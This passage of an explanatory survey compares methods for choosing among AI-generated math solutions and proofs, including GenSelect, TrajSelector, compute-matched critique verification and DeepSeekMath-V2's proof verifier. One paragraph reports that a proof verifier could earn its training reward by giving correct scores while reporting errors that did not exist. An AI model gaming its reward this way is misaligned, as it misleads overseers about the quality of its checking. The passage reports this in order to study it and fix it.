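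Eight runs of GenSelect solved 13 more problems than voting, or about 30% of the problems that voting missed but at least one candidate had solved. This lead would be convincing if the two methods had differed on no more than about 42 problems. With a stronger generator, DeepSeek-R1-0528, accuracy also rose, from 84.0% with voting to 87.1% with a vote over 32 runs of GenSelect. Both methods scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, but on the harder HMMT problems accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.7%.

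### Scoring from the generator's hidden states

A separate verifier has to process the generator's trace from scratch. TrajSelector avoids some of this repetition by reusing the generator's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each token and uses to predict the next one. Yu and colleagues take the hidden state at the end of each step from a frozen Qwen3-8B generator and pass the sequence to a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This model estimates how likely each step is to be right, and the candidate's score is the average of these estimates.

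To train the scorer, Yu and colleagues collected 133,700 traces, half of them with a correct final answer, and gave every step the label of its trace. In the terms used here it is an outcome verifier, although they call it a process model. Cobbe and colleagues labelled tokens the same way in 2021. A wrong trace contains many sound steps, so these labels are noisy. The scorer therefore has a third option besides "right" and "wrong", a buffer for doubtful steps. If $r_t$, $w_t$ and $b_t$ are the three probabilities for step t, and y is 1 for a trace with a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the loss is

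$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[y\ln(r_t+b_t) + (1-y)\ln(w_t+b_t)\Big]$$

Putting a step in the buffer counts as correct whichever label the step has, so a doubtful step need not push the scorer in the wrong direction. As stated, this rule would give zero loss if the scorer put every step in the buffer, so something else in the training must prevent that. The scorer with a buffer selected samples better than an ordinary two-way classifier.

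Yu and colleagues tested the method on 260 problems from six competition-style benchmarks, including AIME and HMMT. The table gives the total number solved.

| Selection rule | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 111 | 108 | 122 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 106 | 112 | 113 | 119 |
| EurusPRM | 111 | 107 | 122 | 127 |
| TrajSelector | 121 | 124 | 130 | 137 |
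| Coverage (ceiling) | 131 | 148 | 161 | 168 |

A single sample solved 107 problems. With 32 candidates, TrajSelector solved 13 more problems than voting, and its average accuracy with each benchmark weighted equally was 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for voting. It also beat all seven larger verifiers in the comparison, most of them process verifiers with about 7 billion parameters. Only one of the seven, EurusPRM, did better than voting. The Qwen process verifier solved five fewer problems than voting, although it had beaten voting when choosing among eight short solutions.

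Voting did worse with ten candidates than with five, which shows how noisy these counts are. TrajSelector's lead is more credible because it appears at all four pool sizes.

It is less clear that the hidden states explain the small scorer's results. The scorer was trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, while the larger verifiers were trained on other data, and in earlier experiments verifiers did better on the generator they were trained for. Yu and colleagues also stopped every trace at 10,000 tokens, in both training and testing. Some wrong candidates are probably unfinished, and a scorer trained under the same limit could learn to reject those. A fairer comparison would use a verifier trained on the text of the same 133,700 traces.

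Even so, 0.6 billion extra parameters is a small addition, and the scorer reads only one hidden state per step. The main practical restriction is that a developer who uses a generator through a paid interface normally receives only its text, not the hidden states the scorer needs.

### Counting the cost of checking

A comparison at equal n favours verifiers that write critiques, because it leaves out the cost of writing them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting and checking at equal cost. They assume that the same model writes solutions and critiques, and that its computation is proportional to the tokens it writes. If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V critiques each cost

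$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. For voting, V is zero and C equals S.

Suppose the budget is 256 units and a critique is twice as long as a solution, as with the verifiers that Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned. The last column shows the chance that the pool contains a correct solution if the generator succeeds in 5% of its attempts.

| Critiques per candidate | Cost per candidate | Candidates | Pool has a correct solution |
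|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (voting) | 1 | 256 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 85 | 99% |
| 4 | 9 | 28 | 76% |
| 8 | 17 | 15 | 54% |
| 32 | 65 | 3 | 14% |

Singhi and colleagues found that good results usually took at least 32 critiques per candidate, which leaves only three candidates within the compute budget here. Voting can use 256 candidates on the same budget, but more samples don't help when the most common answer is wrong, so at some point checking candidates becomes a better use of compute than generating more.

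In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match voting's accuracy, enough for about 16 candidates with 32 critiques each. The table gives the computation for checking as a multiple of the computation for voting.

| Model | Benchmark | Cost to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Cost of that gain |
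|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, has the lowest multiples, partly because its critiques were given the same length budget as its solutions. Its gain is hard to trust because it amounts to so few problems. The 2.5% gain on AIME 2025 is less than one of the 30 problems, and the 3.8% gain on MATH is about five problems if it means percentage points.

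These results suggest sampling more solutions until voting stops improving, and generating critiques only after that. Critiques helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30%. Once critiques are worthwhile, the number of solutions S should grow faster than the number of critiques per solution V. For the smaller Llama model, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best S grows with the budget C as $C^{0.57}$ and the best V as $C^{0.39}$, so with ten times the budget, the best allocation has 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

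Methods that don't write many critiques need less extra compute. An ordinary verifier of the generator's size reads each candidate once, which roughly doubles the compute per candidate, and TrajSelector adds much less. GenSelect compares up to 16 candidates in one long comparison. Toshniwal and colleagues tested it by giving half the budget to comparisons.

| Budget | DeepSeek-R1-0528: vote | DeepSeek-R1-0528: half on GenSelect | QwQ-32B: vote | QwQ-32B: half on GenSelect |
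|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 generations | 82.8% | 82.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 16 generations | 84.4% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| 32 generations | 84.4% | 87.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

GenSelect was ahead in five of the six cases, with much smaller budgets than separate critiques needed to overtake voting. The amounts of compute are only roughly equal, because one of GenSelect's comparisons can differ in length from a solution. GenSelect also takes longer to return an answer, since it can't begin until the solutions are finished.

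### A competition with a five-hour limit

Entrants in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize (AIMO 3) had to make such trade-offs because they had one graphics processor and five hours for 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, reports more than 23 experiments, most of them with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The standard set-up ran eight attempts per problem, let the model execute Python code and took a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident attempts. Over 21 runs, it solved an average of 39.3 problems, ranging from 34 to 42.

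Nitarach mainly tried to make the attempts more varied. One version instructed the model to try small cases first or work backwards in some of its eight attempts, and other experiments changed the temperature. None reliably beat the standard set-up. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0, and raising its attempts to 32 lowered the score to 26 because each attempt then had less time. Nitarach concludes that the model's capability mattered more than any inference-time change he tried.

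The eight-problem difference between the two models is large. Conclusions about the smaller changes are less certain, because most had only one run, and normal variation between runs would hide an improvement of one or two problems.

His explanation, that attempts at a high temperature are already uncorrelated, doesn't follow from his evidence. For a problem with v correct attempts out of N, he estimates the correlation between attempts as

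$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{v}{N}$$

Substituting v/N for $\hat p$ reduces this to −1/(N − 1) for any v, so eight attempts always give −0.143 and three give −0.5. The formula guarantees that all 19 of his estimates are negative, so they carry no information about whether the model repeats its mistakes.

Nitarach notes that none of the changes was a trained verifier, and he names a verifier as the direction left open. The competition's hosts estimated gpt-oss-120b's coverage at about 45.5 problems with 20 attempts per problem. He describes this as six points above his best vote, but his best run scored 42, which is 3.5 points below the estimate. A gap of six fits his average run. Even the 3.5-point gap overstates what a verifier could recover from his pools, which held eight attempts per problem instead of 20.

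### Choosing among proofs

All the methods so far could be compared with voting because the problems had short final answers. Voting is useless for proofs because valid and invalid proofs of a theorem end with the same statement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for proofs. It writes an analysis of a proof and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

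Mathematicians scored the first training proofs, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores. But the verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real, and added its judgement to the reward. The checker's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

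The verifier was also used to train the generator, which learned to assess its own proofs, so this is not reranking with a frozen generator. But one experiment comes close to best-of-n. For 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the final model wrote and revised 32 proofs per problem, then selected one using its own scores. The selected proofs were significantly better than the average proof. The verifier used in training also judged proof quality, so this result would not reveal any errors that both models miss.

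For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in all. It kept the proofs with the highest average scores, used the analyses to write improved versions, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had earned full marks on that year's IMO, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

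Shao and colleagues don't separate the contributions of selection and revision to the result. On the problems the system fully solved, its proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, they report. If a flawed proof had an independent 90% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 64 only about once in 850 attempts. But the checks all come from one model, so a gap that the model can't detect would pass every time.
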